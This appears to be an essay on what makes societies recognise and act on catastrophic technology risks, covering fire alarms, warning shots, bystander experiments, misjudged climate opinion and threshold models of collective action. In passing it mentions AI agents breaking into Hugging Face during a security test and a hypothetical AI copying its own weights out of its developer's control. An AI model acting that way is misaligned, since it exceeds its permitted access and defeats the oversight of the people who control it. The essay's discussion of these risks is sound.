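# Social Triggers and Signals for Concern about Catastrophic Technology Risk

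## What a fire alarm, a warning sign and a warning shot are

Debates over nuclear power, ozone-depleting gases and genetically modified crops have raised the question of what would lead a society to agree that a new technology may cause a catastrophe and that it is time to act. In the past decade, people who study the risks of artificial intelligence have argued about this question at length. Evidence about the technology is not enough to produce agreement, which also depends on what people know about each other's views. In any society some people see a danger early, some deny it, and many keep their worry private until they can tell how others are reacting.

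Writers use "fire alarm", "warning sign" and "warning shot" loosely. *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), which the research group AI Impacts compiled from the history of technologies other than AI, begins with half a dozen overlapping terms and a caution that people use them inconsistently. Two people can disagree about whether AI will give a "warning shot" simply because only one of them thinks the term requires deaths.

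### Common knowledge and the fire alarm

In this debate, a fire alarm is a signal that makes it common knowledge that it is time to act on a danger and socially acceptable to do so. A fact is mutual knowledge in a group when every member knows it, and common knowledge when every member also knows that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class whose instructor will be late. Every student knows this, but each may think she is the only one who does. Then one student says aloud that the instructor will be late. The students learn nothing new about the instructor, but his lateness is now common knowledge.

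The difference affects behaviour if each student would like to go for coffee but does not want to be the only one walking out. Before the remark, everyone stays because nobody has any reason to expect company. They would stay even if each student had glimpsed Peter's message on the others' phones but supposed that nobody had seen hers. Each would then know that all the others know. But Ann would think that Ben believes he is the only one who knows, so she would expect him to stay and would stay too. Ben would reason the same way about Ann. The spoken remark lets them leave together because everyone hears it and sees everyone else hear it.

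A signal of this kind can therefore be poor evidence and still get people to act, provided it is public enough. Real fire alarms may or may not work this way. The strict definition of common knowledge is also an idealisation, since no population of millions has endless layers of knowledge about what others know. Philosophers and economists have developed weaker notions, such as approximate common knowledge, for cases where the strict kind seems unattainable. To act on a technological risk, people probably need something like confidence that most others will find concern reasonable.

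Definitions of a fire alarm differ on what must become common knowledge. The entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, says a fire alarm creates common knowledge that a technology poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or comparably permanent ruin. Under the definition AI Impacts uses, everyone must know that it is time to act and that nobody will look silly for acting. A society could easily meet the first definition without meeting the second, because its members might all accept that a technology is dangerous and still think it embarrassing to propose stopping it this year.

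### Warning signs, near misses and warning shots

"Warning sign" is the broadest of the terms. It covers any event or finding that raises concern about a catastrophic risk, whether or not it does harm. The EA Forum's examples for AI include a catastrophic failure by an AI system, a public campaign and an exceptionally persuasive book, so a warning sign need not contain any new fact about the technology, or even be relevant to it. AI Impacts counts the cloning of Dolly the sheep, announced in 1997, among the warning signs for genetically modified organisms, although Dolly hurt nobody and had little to do with crops. Opposition to modified organisms rose by double digits in many European countries between 1996 and 1999. It is hard to say how much of that rise Dolly caused, because the mad cow disease scandal happened in the same years and AI Impacts lists the rise as a result of both.

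The term "near miss" comes from safety engineering. The UK Ministry of Defence's safety glossary, ASEMS's *Definitions*, limits it to an unintended event that could have caused unintended harm but did not. A looser usage also covers events that did far less harm than they might have. An event can be a near miss even if nobody hears of it, but it is a warning sign only if it worries somebody, and many near misses never do. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Trending of Low Level Events and Near Misses* (2005) cautions that the falling number of serious events at nuclear plants could hide many minor events and near misses that operators have not captured.

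"Warning shot" is the most problematic of the three terms. AI Impacts takes its definition from the EA Forum, where a warning shot is a global catastrophe that indirectly lowers existential risk by making people more concerned about later catastrophes. Taken literally, this definition excludes even Chernobyl and leaves almost no past events to learn from. AI Impacts grades the harm from each event in its catalogue, and it rates Chernobyl as catastrophic locally and significant regionally, and Three Mile Island as too small to measure. The only event it rates as causing significant harm worldwide is the COVID-19 pandemic, which it includes under the hypothesis that the virus escaped from a laboratory, and it marks the relevance of that case as unclear.

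Other writers don't require a warning shot to cause harm. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* (2020), defines it as an event that makes a substantial fraction of the people who matter, such as governments and AI researchers, more concerned. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, uses the phrase in its *Q&A* (2026) for early signs that humans are losing control of AI systems, which policymakers are supposed to catch before serious damage occurs. *Warning shots: a theory* (2026), a post in the newsletter The Real AI, uses both senses. It starts with a "warning shot" on the scale of Chernobyl or the September 11 attacks, then refers to "less harmful warning shots" such as the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which AI agents undergoing a security test broke into a platform for sharing AI models.

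It seems more useful to define a warning shot broadly, as an event short of the feared catastrophe that shows the danger, with or without large-scale harm. If an event counts only when it has raised concern, nobody can sensibly ask whether a warning shot will raise concern, which is one of the things people most want to know. *Warning shots for AI existential risk: will society answer* (2026), an essay that favours halting work on more capable AI, distinguishes whether a warning shot occurs from whether it succeeds, meaning that it leads to effective action. One of its candidates is a near miss in which someone catches an AI system copying its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, out of its developer's control.

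AI Impacts also lists some related terms. A "trigger event", from the theory of protest movements, is a shocking and highly publicised incident that dramatises a social problem. A "Sputnik moment" makes a country feel that it must act, typically because a rival has a technology that it lacks. An alarming event can therefore push a government to build technology faster.

### Artificial general intelligence

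Most of the recent argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) collects the more precise definitions that forecasters use. One requires a system to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Another divides intelligence into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts psychological tests for each. A third requires a measurable effect on the whole economy. A system could meet one definition and fail the others, and the survey concludes that much of the apparent disagreement about timelines (forecasts of when AGI will arrive) comes from these differences in definition.

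More evidence does not necessarily help. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) recalls the dispute in 2023 after researchers reported "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model. Critics and supporters largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the science journalist George Musser describes "AGI" as a technical term whose meaning has slipped as it spread.

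By September 2026 the dispute had moved to whether AGI already exists. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. The same test can also give different results depending on the software used with the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

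### Yudkowsky's claim and Grace's reply

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that AGI has no fire alarm. He meant that people could dispute any sign short of a working AGI, so no sign could make concern socially safe for everyone. People say they are too uncertain about the technology to act, but he thought much of that feeling was worry about what others will think. He proposed a test for someone who gives AGI even odds of arriving within some number of years and finds this too uncertain to act on. She imagines that everyone else gives the same odds and considers it right to act on them. If she is no longer reluctant, uncertainty about AGI was not the cause of her reluctance. Yudkowsky expected the disagreement to last almost until the end, so he concluded that anyone waiting for general agreement would wait too long and should start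 work at once.

Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, agrees with about half of this. She tentatively accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people underreact to danger, but she thinks it slows them rather than paralysing them. In her account, concern usually builds in small steps. One person asks whether anyone smells smoke, another thinks they do, a third goes to look, and at each step the group becomes a little more or less worried. A few people speak early despite the embarrassment, which makes it easier for others to follow. She thinks worry about the ozone layer and the first gene-splicing experiments grew this way, with no single moment that freed everyone to act. She is agnostic about whether AGI will have a fire alarm. Because people seldom have one for any danger and still manage to respond, she argues for working on the general social pressure against caution.

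Neither Yudkowsky nor Grace recommends waiting, but they differ on what will happen between now and AGI. Yudkowsky expects the uncertainty to stay much the same, while Grace expects both the evidence and the public conversation to keep developing. *Warning shots: a theory*, written by a campaigner who has watched the subject for more than fifteen years, reports that concern has grown steadily, with a very fast rise since the start of 2026. That is one campaigner's impression, but it fits Grace's account. It does not settle the matter in her favour, because the same paper allows that concern may not grow fast enough, and Grace grants that the usual process does not look obviously up to the challenge. If AGI arrives before concern has grown enough, the outcome is the one Yudkowsky feared.

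### Four questions in the dispute

The disagreement involves four questions that a person can answer independently: whether groups suppress worry, whether anyone can read the signs in time, who suffers for speaking up, and whether a recognised warning leads to action.

Whether groups suppress worry is a psychological question, and both Yudkowsky and Grace start from a 1968 experiment in which people stayed seated in a room filling with smoke when others were present. Grace doubts that the experiment shows as much as it seems to, because a calm group may be sensibly pooling its members' impressions rather than hiding its fear, and the person who is alone may be too jumpy.

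Even in a society where nobody feared embarrassment, the signs would be hard to read because of the technology itself. If a breakthrough two years before AGI looks just like one twenty years before it, candid people will still disagree about which they have seen. Harm may be no better a guide. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares remark in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, does not destroy a tenth of the planet. People could extrapolate from damage that grew in step with capability, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect that pattern.

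Somebody also has to speak first, and that person takes a risk that later speakers mostly avoid. Grace compares the first person out of the building to someone who has bet their reputation on there being a fire. The size of the risk will vary a good deal between professions and companies, as will whether the people best placed to see the danger also have the most to lose by announcing it.

Yudkowsky's later work puts more emphasis on how people respond to warnings than his 2017 argument did. He and Soares answer "maybe" to whether there will be warning shots, and spend much of their effort on why people might waste them. Their main example is COVID-19. Experts had worried for years about laboratory leaks and about research that makes viruses more dangerous. Then came a pandemic that a leak might have started, yet as of August 2025 research that makes viruses more dangerous continued largely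 unfettered around the world. It is hard to generalise from this case because nobody has established where the virus came from. Chernobyl had an undisputed cause, and two international treaties on nuclear accidents followed it. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention the September 11 attacks, which led to a great deal of action. The United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and the attacks gave them the opportunity.

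## Why worried people in a group stay still

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published the experiment that both Yudkowsky and Grace start from. Students at Columbia University who had come for an interview filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room. While they wrote, the experimenters blew white smoke into the room through a vent. They stopped after six minutes if nobody had reported it. Some students sat alone, some sat in threes, and others sat with two actors instructed to stay calm and keep writing.

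Of the 24 students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with one of the ten who sat with actors. Somebody reported it in only three (38%) of the eight groups made up of three genuine students.

The 38% reporting rate for groups of three is lower than it looks, because any of the three members could have reported the smoke. If each had behaved as he would have alone, the chance of all three staying silent would have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or less than 2%, and over 98% of groups should have reported it. A group rate of 38% corresponds to about a 15% chance of reporting for each member, not far above the rate among students who sat with actors. Eight groups is a small sample, but a standard 95% confidence interval around three in eight runs from about 9% to 76%, which is still well below 98%.

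The groups were also slow. Only one of their 24 members reported the smoke in the first four minutes, before the room became noticeably unpleasant. All the reports from students sitting alone came within that time. A student alone typically noticed the smoke within five seconds, while the first person in a group to notice it took about 20. Latané and Darley thought that people in a group keep their eyes on their work to avoid seeming to stare. That may be right, but noticing the smoke 15 seconds later does little to explain why people stayed silent for six minutes.

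Afterwards, the students who had stayed silent were unsure what the smoke was, but all of them said they had decided it was not a fire. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Several thought the experimenters had pumped in smog to imitate a city, and two suspected a truth gas meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost all said they had paid little or no attention to the other people in the room. This is hard to believe, given how much the presence of others affected their behaviour, so the reasons they gave for staying silent probably deserve some suspicion too.

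There is also a filmed rerun of the experiment, though as a replication it is little better than an anecdote. Dominic Abrams, the psychologist who appears in the film, told Grace when she wrote her reply to Yudkowsky that it was a genuine experiment but that his team never wrote it up. He recalled that people were always slower to react when they had company, even in groups with no actors. One woman who stayed in her seat, although a smoke alarm was ringing as well, says on film that she was waiting for somebody else to react, "even just the slightest little thing".

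### How calm could spread

The results suggest that students in a group reassure one another by hiding their worry. A student sees smoke and feels a little worried. He does not want to look frightened, so he keeps a straight face and glances at the others. The other two are doing the same, and he takes their apparent calm as evidence that the smoke is harmless. As he grows calmer, he shows even less worry, which reassures the other two further.

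Suppose that three people each think there is a 40% chance of fire, but each looks like someone who puts it at 20%. If each averages their own estimate with what the other two seem to believe, all three come down to about 27%. If they keep showing only half of what they feel, their estimates fall to about 18% in the next round and 12% in the one after, even though nobody has learned anything new about the smoke.

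The loop works only if people don't allow for the worry that others are hiding. Someone who realised that the others were hiding half their worry would double what he saw, return to 40% and stay there. It's a little odd that people don't do this, since each knows he is hiding some of his own worry.

In Yudkowsky's account, which differs slightly from the one Latané and Darley preferred, the people in the room remain uneasy but stay because they are afraid of looking foolish. Latané and Darley thought it more likely that someone sitting among relaxed people never comes to see the smoke as dangerous. A person who is secretly worried may need only some sign that it is acceptable to leave, whereas a person who believes the smoke is steam has to change their mind about what it is.

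What happened in the room is usually called pluralistic ignorance, which means that most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most others do not. This may describe the first minute well. But if the students told the truth afterwards, most of those who stayed silent had talked themselves out of worrying by the end, and they shared a mistaken view of the smoke. Latané and Darley did not interrupt the students to ask what each thought the others believed, so the experiment does not measure pluralistic ignorance directly.

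### Other reasons to stay seated

Grace calls the fear of looking scared "fear shame". During the COVID-19 pandemic, she was embarrassed to wear a heavy-duty respirator among people without one, even when wearing it had no other downside for her.

On reflection, though, she found that many acts unrelated to fear are hard in much the same way. She expects it would be hard to walk out on a room of people filling in questionnaires if hundred-dollar bills seemed to be falling outside the window. Correcting a professor's equation in front of a large class is also hard, and a friend told her that going without a mask among masked people felt about as hard as wearing an oversized one. The students may have been reluctant to do anything conspicuous.

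Grace raises the possibility that leaving a group is a bid for the others to follow, and that it is humiliating when everyone ignores it. An experimenter could distinguish this from fear shame by having a student announce that he is going outside because he is an unreasonably cautious person. This admits fear but makes clear that nobody else needs to come. If the announcement makes it easier to leave, the risk of a failed bid was holding him back, whereas if it makes leaving harder, the cause was fear shame. Grace's intuition is that it would make leaving easier.

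Through diffusion of responsibility, a bystander who feels no embarrassment may still do nothing because he assumes that somebody else is dealing with the problem. Darley and Latané tested this in another experiment, in which each student sat in a separate room and heard a fellow participant apparently having a seizure. Of those who believed that nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the victim's voice cut out, compared with 31% of those who believed that four others were listening. The other supposed listeners could not see what the student did, so fear of their judgement does not easily explain the inaction.

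This explanation fits the smoke-filled room less well. The students could see that nobody else was dealing with the smoke, and they were all breathing it. Grace finds it painful to need two theories for such similar results. But it seems likely that people have more than one reason for doing nothing, and that the mix depends on whether they can see each other and who is in danger.

Hortensius and de Gelder (2018) put more weight on reflex. In their view, the presence of other bystanders increases a person's own distress, which causes freezing or avoidance, and some personalities are more prone to this than others. This explanation is easier to apply to the woman in the filmed rerun, who said she needed prodding, than to the students who offered theories about steam.

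### Whether the group or the individual is wrong

Grace points out that the experiment shows only that groups and individuals behave differently, not that the silent group is the one making the mistake, as every explanation so far assumes. Three people who pool their doubts about the danger have less reason to get up and look than one person with only their own doubts. Deferring to two companions who seem to have considered the smoke and are unconcerned is even more reasonable, so the results with actors don't surprise her.

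The silent students were also right, since there was no fire. Researchers can't put people in real danger, so their conclusion that groups underreact depends on subjects believing the staged danger is real. Several students said they half suspected an experiment, and if they did, a real fire might have produced a different result.

Grace suspects that people are too jumpy when alone. Latané and Darley considered a similar idea, that being with others makes people braver, but rejected it because company seemed to change what the students thought the smoke was, not how much danger they said they could stand. Grace is less sure that the two are separate, because a wish to be fearless could affect how someone interprets smoke.

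Reporting smoke takes a minute, and ignoring a fire can be fatal, so the report is worth making even if a fire is quite unlikely. By that standard, the students who sat alone behaved more sensibly than the groups, even though nothing was burning. Grace accepts that the groups appear to be the ones at fault in cases like this, but she thinks such cases are too narrow to support a general claim that society is biased against caution.

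Grace also gives some evidence that groups can encourage fear. People talk of panics as something to avoid starting, which would be strange if groups always suppressed fear. When she polled her Twitter followers, a decent fraction said they more often felt social pressure to take a precaution than pressure not to. The sample is weak, but it is easy to think of fears that people advertise on slender evidence. Grace suggests that this happens once an issue has sides. People who voice a fear that their own side shares can expect its support, and they care little if the other side laughs. Embarrassment would then suppress fear mainly at the start, when hardly anyone has spoken. Overall, she guesses that the pressures against showing fear are somewhat stronger than the pressures to show it.

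### Bystanders outside the smoke-filled room

Later research confirms that people are less likely to act when others are present, but the effect is much smaller than the 1968 figures suggest. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 effect sizes from studies with more than 7,700 participants and found an average effect of −0.35 standard deviations. By a common conversion, that would lower a 75% chance of acting to about 61%. The drop from 75% to 10% among students who sat with actors is about five times as large on the same scale.

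An effect of average size would do little to stop a group from reporting smoke. If each of three people has a 61% chance of reporting it, and they decide independently, at least one will report it 94% of the time. The effect has to be very strong for whole groups to stay silent as often as they did in 1968.

Fischer and colleagues also found conditions that weaken the bystander effect. People were less inhibited by company when they perceived the situation as dangerous, when a perpetrator was present and when the bystanders were not strangers. Genuine bystanders inhibited them less than actors told to do nothing. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, become more agitated, and so help more. Latané and Darley used ambiguous smoke, a room of strangers and, in one condition, passive actors, so several features of their experiment favoured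 a strong effect. Many technological risks are at least as ambiguous as smoke from a vent, though results about minutes in a waiting room may not carry over to decades of public debate.

Bystander research became famous largely because of the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which 38 people supposedly watched without helping. Historians and psychologists have since questioned that story. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied surveillance footage of real public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. From 1,225 clips, they kept 219 that clearly showed a conflict and began before the police arrived. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of these, with no significant difference between the cities. Each additional bystander raised the odds of intervention by about 10%.

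Earlier studies found much lower rates. A study of official case files found attempts at mediation in only 10.8% of disputes, and observers in bars recorded calming interventions in between 26% and 40% of assaults. Philpot and colleagues think that files and observers miss much of what happens in a chaotic fight. Their own definition of intervention was broad enough to include a calming gesture or consoling the victim, though in a subsample of 85 clips they found just one in which consolation was the only help anyone gave. Their footage had no sound, so they could not count anyone who only shouted at the fighters to stop.

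The footage is consistent with the laboratory results, because a crowd can make each member more hesitant and still be more likely to include someone who acts. On average, about 16 people were present at each conflict and fewer than four of them intervened, so more than three-quarters did nothing, yet the victim usually got help. Philpot and colleagues did not test whether each person would have been more willing to act if no one else had been there.

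This gives some support to Grace's view that a few people will break the silence. But everyone can recognize a street fight, and a handful of people can break it up. A few people worried about a technology usually cannot stop it by themselves. They need many others to join them, so what those others believe about each other matters.

### Misjudged concern about climate change

To detect pluralistic ignorance in a whole society, researchers need to compare how many people hold a view with how many are thought to hold it. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) did this for climate change in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*. They asked 6,119 Americans to estimate what percentage of the country was at least somewhat concerned about climate change and what percentage supported various policies. They took the true figures from surveys by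 Yale University's climate communication programme, which were conducted in the same year by the same survey company and used the same policy descriptions.

About 66% of Americans were worried about climate change, but the average guess was that 43% were. Support for a carbon tax that returns its proceeds to the public was 67%, and the average guess was 37%. Support for building wind and solar power on public land was 80%, and the average guess was 43%. Depending on the question, 79% to 88% of the sample guessed too low. Republicans guessed lower than Democrats, but Democrats also guessed below half on every question. People were no more accurate about their own state than about the country.

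Sparkman and colleagues cite earlier research in which many congressional staffers also made this mistake, underestimating how popular limits on carbon pollution were in their own districts. A politician who relies on advice from such staffers might drop a policy that most of her voters want.

The pattern extends beyond the United States. For *Globally Representative Evidence on the Actual and Perceived Support for Climate Action*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues interviewed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. They found that 69% were willing to give 1% of their income to fight climate change, and 89% wanted their governments to do more. On average across countries, people guessed that 43% of their compatriots would give the 1%, and Our World in Data notes that they guessed too low in every country. This misjudgement could make people less willing to act, because many are conditional cooperators,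 who contribute more readily to a common good when they believe that others contribute too.

Part of the gap may come from how people guess when they are unsure. Someone with no idea of a percentage tends to say 50, which is an underestimate if the true figure is 66. The American guesses clustered around 50%, but also around 25%, and the averages fell below half. Uncertainty alone would not lead people to think that a minority holds what is actually the majority view.

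The figures for real support may also be too high, because people can tell an interviewer they would give up 1% of their income without having to do it. *Current surveys may underestimate climate change skepticism* uses list experiments in Germany and the United States to get around people's reluctance to admit an unpopular opinion. Half the respondents see a few harmless statements, and the other half see the same statements plus a sensitive one. Each person reports only how many they agree with. The difference between the two averages estimates the share of people who hold the sensitive view, without any individual revealing it. If sceptics are keeping quiet in ordinary surveys, then some people are hiding a lack of concern, whereas the students in the smoke experiment are supposed to have hidden their concern. These sceptics would have to be very numerous to account for the whole American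 gap, which is more than 20 percentage points on every question. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, a study in 63 countries, also found high average support for climate policies, at 72%, but it too relied on what people were prepared to say.

Climate change differs in one respect from the loop in the smoke-filled room, where people are supposed to misread each other and become calmer as a result. Most Americans thought their compatriots were unconcerned, but two-thirds were worried anyway. A false belief about other people may therefore do more to keep worried people from speaking and organising than to stop them worrying. The 63-country study is weak evidence for this. Only 57% of participants were willing to share information about climate change on social media, ranging from 18% in Latvia to 93% in Kenya, but people have many other reasons not to post about the climate.

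Sparkman and colleagues found that people guessed lower if they lived in more conservative places or followed conservative news. They also mention that beliefs about public opinion tend to lag behind actual opinion, sometimes by decades, especially when opinion has shifted recently and policy hasn't followed. If concern about AI has risen as quickly in 2026 as *Warning shots: a theory* reports, people's impressions of each other's concern could be well out of date.

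Ordinary opinion polls and expert surveys cannot reveal such a lag, because they record only respondents' own views. In one expert survey that Grace helped run, the median machine-learning researcher gave about a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. A researcher could hold that view and still think her colleagues would find it ridiculous. To detect this, the surveyors would also have to ask her to guess her colleagues' answers.

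## How a public signal gets a group to act

A worried person who thinks nobody else is worried may hold back, even without fear of embarrassment, because many responses to a danger work only if others join in. A company can easily replace one engineer who refuses to build a product she thinks is dangerous, but it may have to drop the product if the whole team refuses. In such cases, people may be more likely to act on weak evidence that everybody has seen than on strong evidence that only one of them has seen.

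### A game for two people

Suppose Ann and Ben work on the same project, and each must decide whether to demand that it stop. It stops only if both demand it. Each then gains 9 points if the project was dangerous, or loses 1 point in wasted work if it was safe. If only one of them speaks up, that person loses 4 points, in standing and perhaps in pay. A person who keeps quiet gets 0 points.

Ann has seen test results that imply a 90% chance of danger, so stopping the project is worth 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 1 = 8 points to her. If she speaks up, she gains 8 if Ben joins her and loses 4 if he doesn't, so she should speak up if she thinks the chance of his joining is better than one in three. But Ben has not seen the results, so she puts that chance at one in ten and keeps quiet.

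Now suppose that Ann never saw those results, but she and Ben are in a meeting where a visitor reports a fault that suggests a 20% chance of danger. Stopping the project is now worth only 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1 point, so each needs to be more than 80% sure that the other will object. But they heard the report together, so if people at this company usually object after such a report, Ann and Ben may well be that sure. They would then stop the project on much weaker evidence than Ann had before.

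In this game, weaker evidence has to be more public before people act on it. Suppose Ann emails Ben the alarming test results and expects him to act on them if he has read them. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that he has, that is enough for her to speak up. If she emails him the visitor's report instead, a 50% chance is not enough. Neither case requires the endless layers of knowledge in the strict definition of common knowledge.

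Two people who hear the report together will act on it only if they also share an idea of what people do after a report like that. If each expects the other to ignore it, each is right to ignore it too.

Yudkowsky proposed a test for people who feel too uncertain about AGI to act, in which they imagine that everyone shares their odds and agrees on the response. The game helps to interpret this test. For Ann, it means setting Ben's chance of joining at 100%. If she thinks there is a 20% chance of danger, she would then speak up, so her doubt about Ben had stopped her. If she thinks the chance is only 5%, she would lose half a point on average by stopping the project, even with Ben's help. She would still hesitate, because of her uncertainty about the danger.

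Yudkowsky concludes that people who fail the test are afraid of looking foolish. That doesn't follow in Ann's case, because she might not care what anyone thinks of her and still see no point in losing pay over a protest that achieves nothing. The test works better for work that one person can usefully do alone, such as AI safety research. Other people's agreement should matter less there, so if imagining it removes someone's hesitation, embarrassment is a more likely cause.

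### Thresholds in a crowd

In a crowd, each person has to guess what many others will do. *COU 4*, a set of course notes on mass uprisings, considers one person in a group of a hundred. She compares joining with staying out for every number of others she might expect to take part. Her choice depends on her action threshold, the number of others who must already be acting before she will act.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins, and the thresholds run from 0, 1 and 2 up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That brings in the person with threshold 1, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces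 the person with threshold 1, the same window breaks, but nobody joins because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters first.

The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51, but Granovetter expected newspapers to describe one crowd as radicals and the other as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. By the same reasoning, members of a profession that stays silent about a danger may be almost as concerned as members of one in open revolt.

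Granovetter's rioters respond to how many others they see rioting. If people instead respond to how many they expect to riot, the crowd with no one at threshold 1 has two possible outcomes. The riot can stop at one person, or everyone can riot because each person expects the other 99 to, which is enough to meet even the highest threshold. A public signal that created this expectation would set off the whole crowd without changing anyone's threshold. One extra rioter would also be enough, because both people with threshold 2 would then join, and everyone else would follow in turn.

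Let F(x) be the share of the crowd with a threshold of x or lower. If a share r is acting now, the share acting in the next round is F(r), and growth stops when F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this rule to crowds whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. If nearly everyone's threshold is close to the average, hardly anyone is willing to start. As the spread widens, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. The average threshold is still 25, but enough people now have low thresholds to bring in the rest.

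Chance also affects whether a group acts. Suppose that every threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common in a city, and that a crowd of 100 gathers at random. Granovetter calculated a 37% chance that the crowd contains nobody willing to start a riot, and a 14% chance that it contains one such person but nobody willing to be second. About half of these crowds would therefore produce at most one rioter. Similarly, a society could ignore one warning and respond massively to a similar one a year later only because different people were paying attention.

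Friendships also affect who joins. Granovetter gives the example of a man who will join a riot once half the crowd has. If 48 of 100 people are rioting, he would normally stay out. But if he has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of them rioting, and gives each friend twice the weight of a stranger, the rioters seem to him to make up 52.5% of the crowd, and he joins.

The evidence that real groups behave this way is weaker than the mathematics. Granovetter cites a 1977 test by David Dozier, who used records of when women in 23 Korean villages took up family planning. Dozier estimated what determined the women's thresholds in 18 villages, then predicted how adoption would proceed in the other five. The threshold model did much better than standard methods if the estimates explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse if they explained less. Granovetter urged caution because some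 of the data behind the estimates could not have been collected before the women made their choices.

In Granovetter's model, people also follow their thresholds exactly, so one missing person can stop a riot permanently. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) adds occasional mistakes, so some people join too early and others hold back or drop out. With thresholds averaging 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, about a quarter of crowds without mistakes reached nearly full participation, and the rest stalled. With an average error rate of 3%, crowds of 100 reached full participation within 25 rounds and crowds of 1,000 within ten. Groups of ten stayed unpredictable because fewer people could join by mistake.

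This should make a large society less likely to stay inactive because one particular person is missing. But a round in the model has no fixed length, and twenty-five rounds of public debate could take decades. Everyone in the simulated crowds could also see how many others had joined, while people can seldom see how many others privately worry about a technology.

### Hidden preferences and sudden shifts

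The economist Timur Kuran, in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), used a similar model to explain why revolutions surprise people. He uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly supporting a position one privately rejects. In his model, each person weighs the rewards for siding with the government or the opposition, which grow with the size of each side, against the discomfort of misrepresenting their own views. In an interview with Mounk, Kuran added that this discomfort varies from person to person. Those who feel it most are the first to switch sides, which makes switching easier for others.

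In one of Kuran's examples, the opposition begins with no public supporters. If people believe its share of support is below 20%, too few switch to sustain that belief, and its support falls back to zero. If they believe its share is above 20%, each group that switches draws in a less committed one until everyone supports the opposition. Kuran suggests that exposing how many people hide their views could push expectations past such a threshold. A survey showing that most people privately share a worry might do this.

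Such a revelation works only if enough people privately want change. In another of Kuran's examples, too few do, and a revolution can't start whatever people believe about others. Private discontent is also not enough by itself. He describes a society in which a fifth of the population wants the opposition's full programme, but everyone still supports the government in public. Making dissent safer can also have very different effects, raising the opposition's support from zero to 5% in one example and from zero to 100% in another.

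Kuran's main historical case is Iran. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. As late as December, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out the following April.

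It is well documented that the revolution surprised people, but harder to show that hidden discontent was the reason, because much of the evidence for that discontent comes from accounts written afterwards. Kuran himself notes that once a revolution has won, people have reason to exaggerate how early they turned against the old regime. Iranians also had a secret police to fear. People in a democracy who worry about a technology mostly risk less by saying so, so there may be less hidden concern for a public signal to bring out.

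A signal can get people to act without giving them any information about the merits of a cause. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) models a revolutionary vanguard that uses violence to change public beliefs about how widespread opposition is. In the model, the same society can end up in an equilibrium where a revolution may happen or in one where it certainly will not. Publicity could also discourage action. If worried people overestimate how many others agree with them, an accurate count will make them less willing to speak.

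### What fire alarms do in real fires

Grace doubts that even literal fire alarms work the way Yudkowsky's metaphor requires. Yudkowsky argues that an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, and that people leave because the alarm makes leaving socially safe. Grace answers that people often don't leave. In the filmed rerun of the smoke-filled room experiment, people sat through both smoke and a ringing alarm. In another filmed experiment, people who heard a fire alarm stayed put, many of them increasingly nervous, and quite a few assumed that someone would lead them out if it was important. She also collected tweets from the summer of 2021 about people ignoring alarms at an airport, a hospital and a meeting with representatives of the town fire marshal.

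Grace's most serious case is the 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester, which killed ten people, all in the restaurant. The evacuation researcher Ed Galea said that diners who could see the smoke and hear the alarms thought they had time to finish the meals they had paid for. Grace is not sure how well supported this explanation is, and she allows that the alarm may instead have come too late.

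This evidence shows that alarms can fail, but not how often, because people are more likely to tweet about an alarm that everyone ignored than about an orderly evacuation.

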